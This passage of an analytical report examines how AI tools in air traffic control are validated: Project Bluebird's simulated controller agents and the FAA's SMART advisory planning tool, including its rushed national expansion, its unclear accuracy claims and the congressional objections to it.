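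The most recent study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026), again used Hawk and Falcon. It reported what controllers thought while watching the agents on a display that marked the aircraft behind each decision and, for Falcon, also showed its plans. The controllers found the displays helpful but often judged the agents' work below professional standards. They criticised Hawk for treating an aircraft as a risk when another was catching up with it by only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. Hawk had failed the examination for taking too little care, but its developers can't fix its safety grade just by making it more cautious everywhere, because it was already too cautious in cases like this.

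Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be safe and transparent and still not earn controllers' trust if it doesn't work to their standards. Trust also fell when controllers saw the same mistake repeated. Providers therefore have a practical reason to examine an agent's technique, since controllers who distrust a tool may ignore it when it is right.

Aerospace America reported a plan to feed an agent live traffic data in 2026, but the project appears to have published no results from it. Live data would expose the agent to real winds, aircraft weights and pilots. But the real aircraft would follow the human controllers' instructions, so whenever the agent's instructions differed, the digital twin would have to simulate their effect. The longer the agent's traffic diverged from the real traffic, the more the result would again depend on the simulator.

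Outside researchers can now run similar tests with Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the twin with environments for training learned agents. The project cannot release the college's sector and exercises, but it plans to publish comparable ones. Published exercises would let teams compare their agents, but developers could then train on them, so an examiner would still need a hidden set. According to NATS (2026), the company also used a platform based on the twin to help assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

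## The US traffic-planning tool SMART and a limited first deployment

Project Bluebird's agents have so far controlled only simulated aircraft. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI-assisted tool that the FAA uses to plan traffic flows, has affected real flights since 21 September 2026. The FAA limited the tool to advising traffic planners, so controllers still keep aircraft apart, and for the first seven weeks used it only for the three main airports around Washington, D.C. Such limits reduce the harm a poorly tested tool can do, so they can partly make up for missing test results.

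### What the tool predicts and who acts on it

Airlines plan their schedules separately, so too many flights may be due at one airport or in one block of airspace at the same time. Hourly totals can hide these peaks. If an airport can handle 15 flights every 15 minutes, a schedule of 58 in an hour looks acceptable, even if 22 are due in the same 15 minutes. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, describes an operation that mostly reacts to such bottlenecks and has little ability to anticipate them.

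SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends different routes or departure times. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to control facilities, whose managers decide whether to adopt them.

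Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company, builds SMART. Its similar product, Flyways AI, already helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) gives the contract's value as $875 million over 12 years. That sum covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, the replacement for the FAA's ageing flow management system.

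### How much is machine learning, and what testing came first

The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, attributes the tool's forecasts to AI without naming a method. In May, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency had challenged three vendors to bring machine learning into the design, as reported in CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes the system as predictive AI and machine learning rather than generative AI. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI".

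The FAA does not appear to have published which of SMART's outputs come from trained models rather than ordinary code, what data those models were trained on, or whether ASI retrains them in service. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of SMART is opaque or whether the version in use today is the one the FAA tested.

According to Davis, officials said that phased operational testing, staff training and assessments preceded the national expansion, but the FAA has released no results from them. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk management document, and whether it had waived or shortened any review to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

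The letter also raised the question of how SMART should be classified. A White House budget office memorandum classifies AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Such AI requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment, and operator training. The FAA has not said publicly whether it puts SMART in this category. It could argue that a planning tool doesn't control traffic, in which case limiting SMART to planning would also reduce the evidence the agency has to produce.

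### What an advisory role protects against

An advisory role makes most errors less severe. If SMART misjudges a storm three hours ahead, controllers still separate the aircraft, and collision avoidance equipment still backs them up. The European attestation rules treat flow management equipment less strictly than controllers' equipment for the same reason. SMART would probably count as Level 1 on EASA's scale.

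SMART also seems to be truly separate from control equipment. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports the FAA's statement that SMART feeds no information directly into the air traffic control system. The agency gave this as one reason for ruling out SMART as a cause of the telecommunications failure that stopped flights nationwide on 13 November, three days after the expansion.

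But SMART's advice determines which aircraft reach a controller's sector, and when. If SMART underestimates the traffic there and managers send several more flights through, the controller has more aircraft to separate and less time for each. The controller can ask for relief, but flights already in the air must still be routed or held somewhere.

A tool that fills spare airspace can make sectors more likely to exceed their safe limits. Suppose a sector can safely take 15 aircraft at once, and the forecast is at least one aircraft too low in 40% of periods and at least four too low in 4%. If planners fill the sector to 12, it exceeds its limit in 4% of periods. If they trust the tool and fill it to 15, it exceeds the limit in 40%, although the forecasts are no worse. SMART could create this risk because the FAA wants it to find unused airspace, and a test of forecast accuracy alone would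 miss it.

Specialists in Washington, the Command Center and local managers review each recommendation before anyone acts on it, but their reviews may not be independent. If each caught half of the bad recommendations independently, one in eight would get through. If the later reviewers relied entirely on the first, half would get through. The local managers know their own staffing and traffic best, but they may have no separate forecast to compare with SMART's. In the Vienna speech recognition trial, controllers left almost half of the system's errors uncorrected, even though the errors were visible on their own screens.

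Accounts also differ on who can reject SMART's recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) cites a report that controllers can follow or ignore them. The FAA assigns that choice to "local leadership", according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. House members asked in their letter whether controllers can still override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it. A validation exercise would have to include whoever makes the final decision, under their normal workload.

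### Three airports, and the option of shadow operation

The first deployment covered Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Bedford said at the launch that the FAA was making "subtle trajectory changes" and advising the Command Center on weather, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. A live trial can show what a replay of old traffic cannot, such as how often managers accept the advice, how airlines respond, and what happens when a data feed stops.

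The limited first deployment also exposes real passengers to risk. The Washington region has some of the country's busiest airspace, and a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter near Reagan National killed 67 people in January 2025. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* describes lawmakers' objections to starting there rather than in less complex airspace. A quieter region would have put fewer flights at risk, but it would also have had less congestion for the tool to relieve.

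Limiting a deployment by location also restricts a planning tool less than it restricts most other systems. Flights to Washington come from all over the country, and rerouting one of them changes the traffic in sectors hundreds of miles away. The three-airport limit therefore restricted which flights SMART could affect directly, but not where the effects could appear.

In shadow operation, the tool runs on live data but nobody acts on its output, so no flight is at risk. The FAA could therefore have run SMART this way nationwide from the first day and collected forecasts for every sector, season and kind of weather. It does not appear to have said whether it did.

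Shadow results can make correct forecasts look wrong, because flow managers continue to intervene with their existing tools. If SMART correctly predicts an overload at 3 p.m. and the managers prevent it by holding flights on the ground, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Evaluators can exclude such periods or estimate what would have happened if every flight had followed its original plan. Shadow operation also can't show whether the advice works, since nobody follows it. A sensible order would be to replay old traffic, run the tool in shadow, let a few facilities use its advice, and then expand, with a separate criterion for each step.

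### From a planned 90 days to national use after 50

The FAA planned to evaluate SMART for 90 days, until 20 December. On 10 November, after 50 days, it extended the tool to all 22 centres that control en-route traffic. The FAA said SMART had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying in total. The published figures don't show what the FAA compared the flights with. A saving of 10 minutes depends on an estimate of how long the flight would have taken on its original route, and it doesn't include any delay to other aircraft along the new one. The figures also omit the recommendations that managers declined, which might show where the tool performs badly.

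The FAA could measure the benefit more convincingly by randomly choosing which approved recommendations to carry out. If flight delays had a standard deviation of 20 minutes (an invented figure), 90 rerouted flights and 90 left alone would be enough to detect a 10-minute difference. The same 180 flights are much weaker evidence about safety. Even if all 180 had been rerouted and none had caused an overload, the zero-failure rule used for the braking system would show only that fewer than 1.7% of such reroutes cause one. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the flights were probably avoiding the same storms.

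The 50 days also missed most of the summer thunderstorm season and all of the winter. The Zurich conflict detector's data had a similar gap.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours an incremental approach, in which the agency starts with lower-risk uses and learns from them before moving to more critical ones. Starting with advice at three airports fits this approach well. Moving from one region to the whole country in a single step fits it only if the agency had already learned what it set out to learn from the first stage, and it hasn't published what that was. The roadmap also distinguishes models that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and the agency hasn't said which kind SMART uses.

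### What a 96% confidence level would have to mean

The FAA seems to have publicly given only one accuracy figure, which Bedford mentioned at a conference on 28 May, before the agency chose ASI. Thales, Palantir and ASI had each built a digital twin of US airspace. CAPA quotes Bedford as saying that all three represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level".

In statistics, a confidence level is how often a method produces a range that contains the true value. A model could reach 96% by giving very wide ranges, such as a forecast that a sector will hold between 0 and 40 aircraft. Bedford may instead have meant that 96% of the predictions were correct, but how much that shows depends on what the models were predicting. If sectors are overloaded in 4% of periods, a program that never predicts an overload is right 96% of the time, which is the same problem as with go-around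 warnings.

The figure could also refer to single flights. If the model has a 96% chance of putting each flight in the right sector at the right time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 15 flights in a busy sector right only 54% of the time. Some of the errors would cancel out in the total count, so a planner would also need to know how accurate that count is.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. The FAA hopes to find problems "days, weeks, and even months in advance", but a model that is right 96% of the time for aircraft already in the air may be much less accurate for flights next week. Nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm months ahead, so at that range a model can at best estimate how often storms will disrupt a schedule.

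An average over all conditions can hide poor performance on the days when planners most need help. If storms affect one day in ten, a model that is right 69% of the time on stormy days and 99% of the time on other days still scores 96% overall.

The remaining 4% can include two kinds of error, which a single percentage counts equally. Falsely predicting an overload delays flights unnecessarily, while missing a real one can leave a controller with too much traffic.

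A usable criterion would have to settle all of these points. The values below are invented.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Whether a sector will exceed its limit in a given 15-minute period |
| Horizon | Two hours ahead |
| Conditions | Separate results for clear weather, storms and a missing data feed |
| Missed overloads | Fewer than 5%, with 95% confidence |
| False alarms | No more than the current system produces |

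Under the zero-failure rule, the tool would have to predict 59 independent overloads in each of the three conditions, 177 in total, without missing any. Nationwide shadow operation could probably supply the cases for clear weather and storms, and the FAA could create the third condition by disconnecting a feed from a test copy.

Even then, the criterion would cover only the forecasts. A digital twin can reproduce past traffic well and still be wrong about the effect of a reroute that nobody has tried. The three vendors also all scored about 96%, so the measure can't have helped the FAA much in choosing between them. The FAA would also need its existing system's score on the same task. If that system already reached 95%, the improvement would be small.

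### Objections, replies and the position in December

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), he said that controllers had not been consulted on the design or trained on the tool. He wanted the suspension to last until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress testing established "beyond doubt" that the technology was safe. No test can remove all doubt, but the FAA could supply both kinds of evidence, which are ordinary parts of a validation.

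Beyer later spoke with Bedford. Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* on 2 October that the conversation had eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later, Beyer co-led the House letter asking for a pause and repeated the demand for controller feedback and independent testing.

ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, replied to the critics in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He said that the machine never makes a decision, that its users are traffic managers and not the controllers who separate aircraft, and that much of the scepticism comes from people who haven't seen the technology. His reply answers the fear that software has taken over air traffic control, but neither it nor a demonstration can establish how often the advice is wrong.

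The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that it had not been involved in the "design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, called the tool a step in the right direction and played down the danger because people still separate the aircraft, but he doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers. The union's absence is a gap in the validation, because controllers would be the first to notice if plans that looked better made their sectors harder to work.

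In October, before the expansion, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments and find out whether the FAA had measurable standards for safety and reliability. No audit findings are public yet. On 24 November, 24 Democrats asked for the data behind the expansion. They also cited claims of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

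Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, to help them choose better routes for their flight plans. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he attributed the expansion to aviation stakeholders who wanted to try the tool on routes outside the capital region. Their interest is a reason to offer the tool more widely, but it doesn't show that the tool is ready.

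Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this claim by giving SMART only the data available before the storm and comparing its advice with what the planners did. It would need to repeat the test for many storms, including ones the planners handled well, since a tool that helps in one case may do harm in others.

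When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not name any. He said that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and kept the tool separate from controllers' systems.
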